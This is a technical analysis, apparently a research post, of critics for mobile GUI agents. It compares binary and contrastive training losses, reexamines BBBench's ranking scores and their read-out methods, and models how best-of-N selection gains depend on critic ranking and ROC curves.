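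This derivation assumes that the wrong actions are independent draws. In GUI training they are often the other elements on the page, but the conclusion still holds. Let $\pi(a)$ be the share of recordings of such a page in which $a$ is the recorded action. If every candidate is present each time, the optimal score is $\log\frac{\pi(a)}{1-\pi(a)}$ for BCE and $\log \pi(a) + c(x)$ for InfoNCE. For shares of 80, 15, 4 and 1 percent, BCE gives 1.4, −1.7, −3.2 and −4.6, and InfoNCE gives −0.2, −1.9, −3.2 and −4.6 plus $c(x)$, so both rank the actions in the same order.

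The free constant matters when scores are compared across pages. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation (2025)* points out that InfoNCE learns the ratio $r$ only up to a multiplicative factor, and *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning (2025)* writes the optimal score with an added term that depends only on the context. A score of 8 could therefore belong to an excellent action on one page and a poor one on another. This doesn't affect picking the best candidate on a page, but it makes a fixed threshold for rejecting actions unreliable.

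Because the ranking depends on $r$, the choice of wrong examples can also change it with either loss. Suppose "Add to Cart" makes up 10 percent of the right examples but 40 percent of the wrong ones, because a model that supplies hard negatives often proposes it, while the Back button makes up 1 percent of the right examples and 2 percent of the wrong ones. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.5, so a critic trained with either loss learns to prefer Back. GAIA's first round of data is less exposed to this problem because its right and wrong examples both come from agents' proposals, so how often the agents propose an action cancels out of the ratio. BBCritic takes its right examples from recordings and many of its wrong ones from a model's proposals, so the frequencies may not cancel.

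### What could still favour InfoNCE

Since the two losses have the same optimal ranking on the same examples, any advantage of InfoNCE must come from optimization, limited capacity, noise or the finite amount of data. This also applies to Sun and colleagues' experiment, where InfoNCE did better when both losses were used to train on the same data.

Their argument is most convincing on optimization. Suppose a page has one plausible wrong action scoring 2 and 57 irrelevant ones scoring −3. Under BCE, the plausible action has a gradient of 0.88, but the irrelevant ones add up to 2.70, so only a quarter of the total gradient goes to the mistake that matters. Under InfoNCE with a temperature of 1, the plausible action gets 72 percent. BCE catches up later in training, and once the irrelevant actions have fallen to −6, the plausible one gets 86 percent of its gradient. But training runs are short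 (BBCritic's two stages take three passes through the data in all), so focusing on the plausible action early could make a lasting difference.

*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) compares a binary loss with a ranking loss of the InfoNCE type and proves that the ranking loss recovers the right probabilities under weaker assumptions. With the binary loss, the score must also account for a constant that differs from one context to the next, and a model with too little capacity may be unable to do this. In the paper's counterexample, two options have true odds of 1 to 3 in one context, and a model trained with the binary loss learns odds of 3 to 7 however much data it has, though it still ranks the better option first.

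Their experiment on real text shows that a flexible model can often account for the constant in its scores. They trained neural networks to predict the next word and measured perplexity (lower is better). With 1,600 negative examples for each right one, the smallest network scored 104.8 with the binary loss and 110.6 with the ranking loss, while the largest scored 75.9 and 77.5. When they added a term that kept the constant roughly equal across contexts, the ranking loss gave lower perplexity in the two larger networks. A GUI critic with billions of parameters is far more flexible than any of these networks and takes the whole screen as input, so capacity is probably not what limits BCE.

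### Noise that shrinks gaps and noise that reverses them

Random labeling errors leave the ideal ranking intact but make it harder to learn. If a right label flips with probability $\rho_+$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho_-$, the probability of the label "correct" becomes

$$\tilde\eta = \rho_- + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\eta.$$

As long as the two flip rates add up to less than one, $\tilde\eta$ rises with $\eta$ and the order stays the same. Flipping 20 percent of labels in each direction changes the three probabilities in the table from 0.85, 0.10 and 0.01 to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.21. The gap in log-odds between the suboptimal action and the distractor shrinks from 2.4 to 0.3. For the difference between these two actions' probabilities to be twice its standard error, one would need about 50 examples of each with the original labels and about 490 with the noisy ones. *Weakly Supervised AUC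 Optimization (2023)* reaches the same general conclusion, that such noise leaves the target unchanged but still harms learning from finite data.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption (2016)* proves that the order is also preserved under many kinds of label noise in which the flip rate varies between examples. But some errors in GUI data can reverse it. If recordings always use the system's Back command, matching labels every click on the equivalent Back icon "wrong", while a bad click within the matching tolerance is labeled "correct". A critic trained with either loss would learn to score the bad click higher.

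Sun and colleagues argue that InfoNCE tolerates doubtful labels better because it only requires the right action to score higher than the others. This argument has some merit. If the recorded action scores 8 and a valid alternative labeled "wrong" scores 4, BCE still pushes the alternative's score down with a gradient of 0.98, while InfoNCE with a temperature of 1 pushes it down with a gradient of only 0.02 because the recorded action is already well ahead.

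When the two scores are close, however, InfoNCE concentrates on the alternative. The ratio between its pushes on two actions labelled wrong is $\exp((s_1-s_2)/\tau)$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their scores and $\tau$ is the temperature. BBCritic's scores are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, and its temperature is 0.02, so an action that scores 0.1 higher than another gets a push about 150 times as strong. The push is equally strong whether that action is a tempting mistake or a valid route that the recording doesn't contain. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning (2022)* describes this trade-off, in which a lower temperature separates similar items better but tolerates fewer mislabeled ones. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss (2020)* calls it the "uniformity-tolerance dilemma". BBCritic's low temperature favours focusing on hard negatives over tolerating doubtful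 labels.

### When two classes also order the ones in between

A critic that learns only to separate optimal actions from everything else may still rank suboptimal actions above distractors. Clémençon, Robbiano and Vayatis (2013), in *Ranking data with ordinal labels*, give a condition under which this works. Let $f_k(x)$ be the distribution of the critic's observation $x$ for actions of grade $k$. An ideal score orders actions correctly for every pair of grades at once, meaning it rises with the ratio $f_k(x)/f_l(x)$ whenever grade $k$ is better than grade $l$. Such a score exists only if no two of these ratios rank a pair of actions in opposite orders. Statisticians call this condition a monotone likelihood ratio.

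If the condition holds, the probability of being optimal is itself such a score wherever it is above zero. With $\pi_k$ as the share of actions that have grade $k$,

$$P(\text{optimal} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne \text{opt}} \frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{opt}}}\cdot\frac{f_k(x)}{f_{\text{opt}}(x)}}.$$

Every ratio in the sum falls as the action looks better, so the probability rises. The critic can then rank the lower grades even if all of them were labeled "wrong". This requires some uncertainty, because a critic that recognized every grade perfectly would give all the lower ones a probability of zero and could not rank them.

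GUI actions can easily violate the condition, because a distractor may look more like the optimal action than a suboptimal action does. Suppose the task is to log in, and the agent proposes clicking "Sign Up" or opening a menu that contains the login page. From the screen, a critic might reasonably give "Sign Up" a 15 percent chance of being optimal and an 85 percent chance of being a distractor, and give the menu a 5 percent chance of being optimal, 90 percent suboptimal and 5 percent a distractor. If only optimal actions were labeled "correct" in training, "Sign Up" would rank higher, with a 0.15 chance of being correct against 0.05 for the menu, although the menu is far more likely to advance the task. Training with InfoNCE on the same labels pushes the scores toward the same order. If annotators had instead labeled every action that advances the task "correct", the menu would rank higher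 under either loss, with a 0.95 chance of being correct against 0.15 for "Sign Up".

When the condition fails, no single score is ideal for all the grades. In an example by Clémençon and colleagues with three grades and three possible inputs, the input ranked last when comparing the lower two grades is ranked first when comparing the upper two. When the condition holds, they show that one can train a separate binary ranker for each pair of neighbouring grades and then look for the ranking that agrees best with all of them. For GUI actions this would take three rankers, each trained with an ordinary two-class loss, but the training labels would have to distinguish all four grades.

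## How well do binary critics order actions of different quality?

A binary critic can in theory learn to rank actions well, but most tests of binary critics don't check whether it has. In OS-Critic Bench, for example, Wu and colleagues show the critic one candidate action per case, so it could pass every case without being able to rank "Buy Now" above "Add to Cart".

In May 2026, Sun and colleagues released BBBench, which tests ranking directly. It has about 31 candidate actions per screen, and human annotators gave each action one of the four grades. Two binary critics ranked these actions worse overall than the general-purpose model they were trained from. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that binary training destroys the ranking. But the number they used to score the binary critics poorly reflects what those critics had judged, and this may explain much of the result.

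### From valid actions to four grades

BBBench covers 591 screens from 102 tasks in more than 50 Android apps. The screens come from MobiBench, for which Im and colleagues had already collected the valid actions at each step. Two language models proposed candidates, human annotators added missing actions and removed wrong ones, and three annotators decided the final list by majority vote.

Sun and colleagues then added the other actions an agent could take on each screen. They extracted buttons, links and text fields from the screenshot and the app's layout data, and took plausible mistakes from another model's proposals. Clicks make up 73 percent of the candidates, and the rest are mostly scrolling, typing and commands such as Back.

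| Grade | Actions | Share | Average per screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1,612 | 8.9% | 2.7 |
| Suboptimal | 652 | 3.6% | 1.1 |
| Semantic distractor | 2,871 | 15.8% | 4.9 |
| Unrelated error | 13,057 | 71.8% | 22.1 |
| Total | 18,192 | 100% | 30.8 |

Three annotators graded each action independently, after practising on 50 examples. They first judged whether the action advanced the task, then how efficient or relevant it was. If at least two annotators agreed, their grade was used. Otherwise, a senior annotator decided by looking at the action's result in the phone emulator.

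The emulator makes these grades more reliable than impressions of a screenshot, but grading still takes some judgment. On the YouTube page, where the task is to subscribe to a channel and the Subscribe button is already visible, BBBench counts opening the channel's menu as suboptimal because it can eventually lead to a subscription. But opening the menu arguably brings the agent no closer to subscribing, which would make it a distractor. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed, so it is hard to know how many of the 652 suboptimal grades are similarly debatable.

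### Two measures of a ranking

The simpler measure is pairwise preference accuracy, which compares two neighbouring grades at a time. Take every pair of actions on the same screen with one action $u$ from the better grade and one action $v$ from the worse. The critic earns one point if it scores $u$ higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. The accuracy is the average over all pairs:

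$$\text{PPA} = \text{mean}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_u > s_v] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_u = s_v]\right).$$

Suppose a critic gives "Add to Cart" a score of 0.4 and three distractors scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Comparing "Add to Cart" with each distractor gives 0, 0.5 and 1 point, so the critic's accuracy is 50 percent. A critic that scores at random also averages 50 percent, as does one that gives every action the same score.

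Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) covers the whole ranking at once. It assigns the four grades values of 7, 3, 1 and 0, from the formula $2^\ell - 1$ with $\ell$ running from 3 for optimal down to 0 for unrelated. It then discounts each value by the action's rank $r$, adds up the results and divides by the sum for a perfect ranking:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_r (2^{\ell_r}-1)/\log_2(r+1)}{\text{the same sum for the ideal order}}.$$

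For the four actions on the sweater page, different rankings give these values:

| Ranking, best to worst | Discounted sum | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Now, Add to Cart, cart icon, Back | 9.39 | 100% |
| Buy Now, cart icon, Add to Cart, Back | 9.13 | 97% |
| Add to Cart, Buy Now, cart icon, Back | 7.92 | 84% |
| Cart icon, Buy Now, Add to Cart, Back | 6.92 | 74% |
| Back, cart icon, Add to Cart, Buy Now | 5.15 | 55% |

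Swapping "Add to Cart" and the cart icon lowers NDCG by less than 3 points as long as "Buy Now" stays on top. NDCG therefore mostly measures how close to the top a critic places the optimal actions, and only weakly reflects how well it separates suboptimal actions from distractors.

A random ranking also gets an NDCG well above zero. On a screen with three optimal actions, one suboptimal action, five distractors and 22 unrelated errors, which is close to the BBBench average, it scores about 49 percent. With one optimal action instead of three, it scores about 42 percent. BBBench also reports NDCG@8, which counts only the eight highest-ranked actions. A random ranking scores about 20 percent on that measure.

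### The scores

The table gives results in percent, and the last three columns are pairwise accuracies. BBCritic is the critic that Sun and colleagues, whose results these are, trained with a contrastive loss. UI-TARS, UI-Venus and MAI-UI are GUI agents.

| Model | NDCG@8 | NDCG, all actions | Optimal over suboptimal | Suboptimal over distractor | Distractor over unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
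| GPT-5 | 78.25 | 84.52 | 77.38 | 59.81 | 74.96 |
| GPT-4o | 74.85 | 80.68 | 80.26 | 47.96 | 69.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 64.52 | 76.75 | 86.90 | 47.17 | 66.13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.92 | 72.62 | 80.66 | 62.47 | 71.35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.13 | 55.50 | 66.60 | 50.69 | 66.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.00 | 75.23 | 75.23 | 52.31 | 74.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.04 | 77.78 | 74.32 | 46.90 | 57.62 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.35 | 56.78 | 71.36 | 51.98 | 57.19 |
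| UI-Venus | 36.12 | 57.03 | 60.39 | 46.80 | 56.89 |
| MAI-UI | 43.11 | 61.83 | 66.62 | 40.23 | 61.40 |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 6.40 | 38.51 | 26.53 | 47.56 | 37.03 |
| GAIA | 46.20 | 63.48 | 77.17 | 45.65 | 55.32 |
| BBCritic-3B | 70.48 | 80.56 | 80.99 | 51.20 | 66.10 |
| BBCritic-7B | 75.09 | 83.19 | 78.72 | 52.67 | 74.10 |

Some of these NDCG scores may be misleading. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues list an NDCG over all actions of 70.5 for BBCritic-3B. That experiment used training data from AndroidControl alone, but 70.5 is also the model's NDCG@8 in the main results, so the column may have the wrong heading. The Gemini models' NDCG hardly rises between the top eight actions and the full list, even though the full list contains every good action. Missing scores on some screens would produce this pattern, and if they are the cause, NDCG understates how well the Gemini models rank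 actions.

### Close to chance at the hardest boundary

None of these models reliably separates suboptimal actions from distractors. GAIA orders 45.65 percent of the pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The smaller BBCritic model reaches 51.20 percent and the larger one 52.67 percent, although Sun and colleagues designed the training partly to sharpen this distinction and write that BBCritic "recovers the action hierarchy". Their claim has better support for distractors and unrelated errors, which BBCritic-7B tells apart 74.10 percent of the time, compared with 57.62 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from.

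Sun and colleagues give no margins of error for these accuracies. For a rough estimate, suppose 300 of the screens contain both a suboptimal action and a distractor, and that the accuracy on a single screen has a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error would then be $35/\sqrt{300} \approx 2$ points. BBCritic-3B's result would be indistinguishable from a coin toss, and BBCritic-7B's would be only slightly easier to distinguish from one. The 7-point gap between GAIA and BBCritic-7B is harder to attribute to chance, but both accuracies are close to 50 percent, one slightly below and the other slightly above.

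Many of the models score below 50 percent here, probably because a distractor by definition resembles the instruction, while a suboptimal action may not. The YouTube instruction includes "search for OpenAI", so the search bar matches its wording, even though the agent has already done the search. The channel's menu doesn't match anything in the instruction. A model that scores actions by how closely they resemble the instruction will systematically get such pairs wrong.

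The task is also difficult because a screenshot doesn't show what a button does. The annotators could run an action in an emulator when they disagreed, but a critic has to predict the result, so even an excellent critic may not get close to 100 percent.

Gemini 3 Pro (62.47 percent) and GPT-5 (59.81 percent) score highest at this boundary, and both are general models with no special training as GUI critics. Stronger general capabilities seem to help, since GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro 12 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen3-VL-8B 5 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But Sun and colleagues argue from GPT-5's mistakes on the YouTube page that these capabilities alone don't solve the problem.

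These general models are slower, though. GPT-5 took 10.8 seconds per item and Gemini 3 Pro took 32.1 seconds, while BBCritic-7B took about 2 seconds per step. Sun and colleagues accessed the general models in January 2026, and nobody seems to have published BBBench scores for newer ones. Current models would probably do better, judging by the differences between model generations in the table.

### Worse than the model they started from?

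GAIA and GUI-Critic-R1 were both trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Over all actions, the base model has an NDCG of 77.78 percent, compared with 63.48 percent for GAIA and 38.51 percent for GUI-Critic-R1. Sun and colleagues write that the binary critics "consistently" score below the base model, and see this as support for their theory that binary training collapses the grades.

The same training improved results on tests of yes-or-no judgment. Wanyan and colleagues report that GUI-Critic-R1 was right 69.20 percent of the time on tasks with new instructions, compared with 54.88 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gains were smaller on unfamiliar apps (2 points) and on websites (4 points). The details of the BBBench scores don't fit well with the explanation that training improved the model's verdicts while ruining its ranking, though that is possible in principle.

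GAIA's pairwise accuracy is 3 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's at ranking optimal above suboptimal actions, and 1 and 2 points lower at the other two boundaries. These small differences can't easily account for a 14-point drop in NDCG. The pairwise accuracies cover only neighbouring grades, so they leave out comparisons between optimal actions and unrelated errors. Most candidates are unrelated errors, and NDCG falls sharply when many of them rank above the optimal actions.

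That would be a strange failure for a binary critic, because separating right actions from absurd ones is the easiest part of its training. Sun and colleagues write that binary objectives enforce a coarse split between optimal and unrelated actions. If the grades had collapsed as they describe, GAIA should confuse suboptimal actions with distractors but still rank optimal actions near the top.

GUI-Critic-R1's scores are even harder to explain by a collapse. A critic that could no longer distinguish two grades would get about 50 percent, but GUI-Critic-R1 gets 26.53 percent for optimal over suboptimal and 37.03 percent for distractor over unrelated. Its scores must contain information about the grades to be wrong this consistently. Reversing its ranking would give accuracies of 73, 52 and 63 percent at the three boundaries, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the first and 5 to 6 points better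 at the other two. The order seems to be reversed, which suggests a problem with how the benchmark reads the score.

The GUI agents in the table have an even lower NDCG than GAIA, between 57 and 62 percent. Their developers trained them to choose actions, not to label actions "correct" or "wrong", so binary labels can't be the only reason that specialised GUI models do worse on BBBench than general ones. Specialised training of any kind may weaken a model's ability to rate actions, or the scoring method may disadvantage these models too.

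### Three kinds of score

Sun and colleagues obtain scores differently for each kind of critic. They ask general models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate each action from 0 to 10. For BBCritic, they measure how closely its internal representations of the instruction and the action match. For binary critics, they use only the logit of "Correct". GAIA and Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore differ in both their training and how their scores are obtained.

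Wang and colleagues' GAIA system ranks the accepted candidates by the probability of the verdict, a procedure that BBBench doesn't test. A single logit omits the critic's score for the other verdict, whereas log-odds compare the logits of "correct" and "wrong".

### The YouTube page, scored by hand

Sun and colleagues list scores for 11 candidates, enough to calculate how the choice of read-out affects GAIA's NDCG on this page.

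| Action | Grade | GAIA's logit of "Correct" | GAIA's verdict | BBCritic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Subscribe" | Optimal | −4.66 | Correct | 8.56 |
| Click the edge of "Subscribe" | Optimal | −4.62 | Correct | 8.50 |
| Open the channel menu | Suboptimal | −5.09 | Wrong | 7.66 |
| Click the OpenAI avatar | Suboptimal | −5.09 | Wrong | 7.47 |
| Clear the search | Distractor | −3.98 | Wrong | 7.38 |
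| Click the search bar (right) | Distractor | −3.92 | Wrong | 7.12 |
| Click the search bar (left) | Distractor | −4.16 | Wrong | 6.81 |
| Go to the home screen | Unrelated | −4.56 | Wrong | 6.78 |
| Go back | Unrelated | −4.56 | Wrong | 5.91 |
| Open an unnamed app | Unrelated | −3.81 | Wrong | 5.31 |
| Type an empty text | Unrelated | −4.84 | Wrong | 5.28 |

Ranking these actions by GAIA's logit gives an NDCG of 51 percent, worse than the 66 percent average for a random order. Ranking them by the emitted words alone, with the two accepted actions first and the nine rejected ones in random order, gives 96 percent on average. Ranking by log-odds would also put the two accepted actions first, provided the verdict is the more probable word, so it would score at least 92 percent even with the other nine in the worst possible order.

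This page also shows why GAIA can do well between neighbouring grades and badly overall. By raw logit, it ranks both optimal actions above both suboptimal ones, a pairwise accuracy of 100 percent. But it ranks the optimal actions below all three distractors and most of the unrelated errors, and none of BBBench's three pairwise accuracies covers those comparisons.

BBCritic orders the page's 11 actions perfectly, but across the benchmark it gets only about half of the pairs of suboptimal actions and distractors right. GPT-5's numerical scores order four of the page's six such pairs correctly, even though it labels all five actions in those pairs "Semantic Error". Sun and colleagues describe a scale of 0 to 10 for general models, but GPT-5's scores here run from −0.90 to 2.90, so they may have prompted it differently for this example.

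On this page, as in the overall results, GAIA ranks optimal actions above suboptimal ones well but still gets a poor NDCG. One page isn't enough to tell how much using log-odds would improve GAIA's score on the whole benchmark.

Ranking actions by the logit of "Correct" raises a further problem for GUI-Critic-R1, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The logit should be read where the verdict is due, because it means very little at the start of the answer, when the model is about to begin reasoning. Sun and colleagues don't specify where they read it. Reading it at the wrong point could produce a meaningless or possibly reversed order.

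### What fairer scoring would test

Log-odds would probably not help GAIA much in telling suboptimal actions from distractors. Its matching program usually labels both "wrong", so training does little to teach GAIA the difference, and on the YouTube page it rejects all five such actions. Sun and colleagues may therefore be right that binary critics are weak at separating the two. Their claim that binary training worsened the overall ranking depends more on how the critic's score is read out than the rest of their case does.

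The choice of candidates may also favour BBCritic. Sun and colleagues built BBBench's candidate lists in much the same way as BBCritic's training data, from all the elements on a screen plus a model's proposals. GAIA was trained on actions that agents had proposed, and an agent would rarely propose to open an unnamed app or type an empty text. GAIA's logits for such commands may be erratic because its training data contained few of them.

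Two checks would separate these explanations without training a new model. The first would score GAIA and GUI-Critic-R1 by their log-odds at the point where they give a verdict. The second would score the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B by its logit for "Correct" instead of asking it for a rating. If the original model's NDCG also dropped to around 60 percent, the scoring method would explain most of GAIA's apparent decline. If it stayed near 78 percent and GAIA's log-odds did no better than its raw logits, the case against binary training would be much stronger. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published either check.

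## How much does a coarse critic limit best-of-N selection?

If a critic only accepts or rejects actions, best-of-N selection improves over the first few candidates and then stops improving. How much this limits performance depends on the agent, the critic's errors and the number of candidates.

### A critic that only accepts or rejects

Suppose the agent's proposals fall into the four grades with the probabilities below, and the critic accepts each grade at a different rate.

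| Grade | Agent proposes it | Critic accepts it | Both | Share of accepted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 51% |
| Suboptimal | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 19% |
| Semantic distractor | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 28% |
| Unrelated error | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.53 | 100% |

The critic recognizes most of the optimal actions and rejects nearly all the absurd ones, but it doesn't distinguish suboptimal actions from distractors.

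The system picks one of the accepted candidates at random. If the critic rejects all of them, the system executes the first. Let $q = 0.30$ be the probability that a proposal is optimal, $a = 0.27$ the probability that it is optimal and accepted, and $s = 0.53$ the probability that the critic accepts it, whatever its grade. The chance of executing an optimal action is then

$$S_N = \underbrace{\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)}_{\text{critic accepts something}} + \underbrace{(q-a)(1-s)^{N-1}}_{\text{critic rejects everything}}.$$

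In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the left-hand part for systems that give up when the critic rejects every candidate. The right-hand part covers systems that fall back to the first candidate instead.

| N | Critic accepts something | System executes an optimal action | Same verdicts, but perfect ranking of accepted actions | Pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
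| 2 | 78% | 41% | 48% | 51% |
| 4 | 95% | 49% | 72% | 76% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 51% | 92% | 94% |

(Pass@N counts only optimal actions as right here.)

The curve flattens because extra candidates help this system only by making the critic more likely to accept at least one, and with four candidates that probability is already 95 percent. Further candidates add optimal actions and accepted mistakes in the same proportion, so the success rate can't exceed $a/s$, or 51 percent.

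### What a better ordering would gain

A critic that ordered all eight candidates perfectly would reach 94 percent, a gain of 43 points. Nearly all of this gain comes from ranking the accepted actions. If the critic kept its verdicts, mistakes included, but ranked the accepted actions perfectly, it would reach 92 percent. Wrongly rejecting some optimal actions accounts for only the remaining two points, because the eight candidates usually include more than one optimal action.

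That calculation treats every verdict as independent, but a critic will usually give the same verdict to the same click. If the screen offers one action of each grade and the critic judges each one consistently, the ceiling for a random pick rises from 51 to 56 percent. Wrong rejections then cause a larger loss, 8 or 9 points with eight candidates, because proposing the same button again doesn't get it accepted. The lack of any ranking among accepted actions is still the larger problem.

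The order of suboptimal actions and distractors matters only when no candidate is optimal, which is the case in 6 percent of steps here. The near-chance results on BBBench for telling these two apart may therefore matter little when the agent is good, but they matter more on hard steps. If only one proposal in twenty were optimal, 66 percent of steps would have no optimal action among eight candidates.

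Executing a suboptimal action is also less serious than executing a distractor, because it still moves the task forward. With many candidates, the accept-or-reject system advances the task in about 70 percent of steps. If the critic rejected every distractor but was otherwise unchanged, that share would rise to 97 percent, even though the critic still couldn't tell optimal actions from suboptimal ones.

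### GAIA's rule already ranks

When GAIA, the binary critic of Wang and colleagues, accepts several actions, the system executes the one with the highest probability from the critic. For example, if two accepted clicks have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60, the system executes the one with 0.95. If the critic rejects every action, the system executes the agent's first proposal.

If the critic puts nearly all its probability on the two verdict words, every accepted action has a higher probability of "correct" than every rejected one. GAIA's rule then selects the same action as ranking all the candidates by log-odds, unless the critic rejects them all, in which case the ranking would still select the candidate with the highest log-odds. In the example above, the critic rejects all eight candidates in only 0.2 percent of steps, but this would happen more often on screens the agent has misunderstood.

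The 51 percent ceiling therefore doesn't apply to GAIA. With the same verdicts, its success rate could be as high as 92 percent if its confidence scores ranked the accepted actions perfectly. It could also be below 51 percent. Iyengar shows that when the top-scoring action is picked, success depends on the critic's precision at the top of the scale, which can be lower than its average precision on accepted actions if it is most confident about some of its mistakes.

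### GAIA's gains with eight candidates

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on recorded tasks with five agents. The table shows step success rates (%) with GAIA's second-round critic and eight candidates. The AndroidControl results are for the high-level version.

| Agent | AndroidControl, alone | With critic | GUI-Odyssey, alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2 | 18.8 | 11.4 | 14.5 |
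| Doubao | 62.4 | 66.0 | 43.8 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.6 | 63.8 | 40.2 | 44.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.0 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 43.3 | 56.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 55.8 | 65.6 | 32.9 | 50.2 |

The critic helps every agent, but the gains are much larger for the two UI-TARS models (9 to 17 points) than for the others (3 to 6 points). GAIA's training data came from those two models, so it included the kinds of mistakes they make. The baseline is each agent working alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain one could get without a critic, for example by executing the action the agent proposes most often.

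A critic's accuracy turns out to be a poor guide to how well it selects. Wang and colleagues used three critics with UI-TARS-1.5 on GUI-Odyssey:

| Critic | Accuracy on single actions | Step success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.9% |
| Reasoning critic | 70.82% | 44.1% |
| GAIA, first round | 83.19% | 47.8% |
| GAIA, second round | 83.56% | 50.2% |

Replacing the reasoning critic with the first GAIA critic added 12 points of accuracy and 3.7 points of step success. The second round added less than half a point of accuracy but another 2.4 points of step success. This may be because the added training data included the first critic's most confident mistakes. Correcting those barely changes average accuracy, but they are the mistakes that best-of-N executes. On AndroidControl, however, the second round lowered the result for UI-TARS-1.0 by 0.4 points.

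Accuracy can also mislead because it pools actions from different steps. A critic can score well partly by recognizing easy steps, where most proposals are right, but this doesn't help it choose between candidates for the same step. Iyengar found this effect in a verifier of software fixes. The verifier ranked a correct fix above an incorrect one 79 percent of the time when the two could come from different tasks, but only 75 percent of the time within a task.

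### How far from the ceiling, and at what delay?

Wang and colleagues plot Pass@N for GPT-4o and UI-TARS-1.5 on GUI-Odyssey. They report that the critic approaches this ceiling but leaves a gap, which they don't quantify.

Results from Sun and colleagues allow a rough estimate for another agent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When it proposed actions on AndroidControl, several versions of their critic ranked the recorded action in their top five in 74.7 to 75.1 percent of steps, even though the quality of their top choices differed by up to 6 points. Pass@8 is therefore probably not much higher than 75 percent. In GAIA's tests, the critic raised the same agent from 60.6 to 63.8 percent. If the ceiling was similar there, GAIA's critic closed only about a fifth of the gap between 60.6 percent and that ceiling.

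More candidates also take more time. Wang and colleagues measured these delays per step, in seconds:

| N | Agent | Critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.47 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 2.23 |
| 8 | 1.26 | 1.99 | 3.25 |

In the paper's measurements, the critic accounts for 86 percent of the time added by going from one candidate to eight, which contradicts the paper's claim that the agent's proposals take most of the time.

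Going from four candidates to eight adds about a second per step. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the critic ranks the candidates. In the example, the accept-or-reject system gains 2 points from the extra candidates, while a perfect ranking would gain 18.

### Why high-scoring errors matter more as N grows

Suppose a system accepts every action that scores above some threshold. A strict threshold accepts few wrong actions but also rejects many right ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of right actions accepted, $T$, against the share of wrong actions accepted, $F$, at each threshold.

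Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that the success rate of best-of-N on a given problem depends only on this curve and on $\pi$, the probability that a single candidate is right. For two candidates, the formula is

$$S_2 = \pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)A,$$

where $A$ is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a random right action outscores a random wrong one (ties count half). The critic in the example has $A = 0.76$ if only optimal actions count as right, and the formula gives the same 41 percent as before.

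For very large $N$, the average quality of the ranking no longer matters. If the curve starts at the origin with slope $T'(0)$, the success rate approaches

$$S_\infty = \frac{T'(0)\,\pi}{T'(0)\,\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

The slope at the origin compares how often right and wrong actions get the highest scores. An accept-or-reject critic gives all accepted actions the same score, so its curve starts with a straight line. In the example, this line has a slope of 2.4, which again gives 51 percent. A graded score can raise the ceiling by ranking right actions above the wrong ones that the critic also accepts, which makes the start of the curve steeper.

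Two hypothetical critics show how much the location of the errors matters. Both rank a randomly chosen right action above a randomly chosen wrong one 98 percent of the time, and in both cases 30 percent of the agent's proposals are right. The overrating critic's only errors are scoring 2 percent of wrong actions above every right action. The overlooking critic's only errors are scoring 2 percent of right actions below every wrong action.

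| N | Overrating critic | Overlooking critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 72% | 75% |
| 8 | 84% | 94% |
| 16 | 80% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 64% | >99.9% |

With two candidates, the critics perform equally well. With more, the candidates are likely to include a wrong action that the overrating critic ranks first, and one such action is enough to make the step fail. The other critic scores some right actions too low, but this becomes harmless because the agent will probably propose another right action that the critic scores correctly.

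On a phone screen, the overrated actions are probably often distractors. But agents may propose a narrower range of actions than this model assumes. Wang and colleagues also sample only from the agent's more probable outputs, which excludes some rare mistakes and some rare good actions.

Dorner and colleagues proved that adding candidates can lower the success rate only if the ROC curve is non-concave, meaning that some higher-scoring actions are less likely to be right than lower-scoring ones. They also proved that results for small $N$ don't determine what happens for large $N$. In their experiments on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, a verifier based on a small language model and one based on a large model did equally well with few samples, but their results diverged with more. Testing a GUI critic with eight candidates is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with 64.

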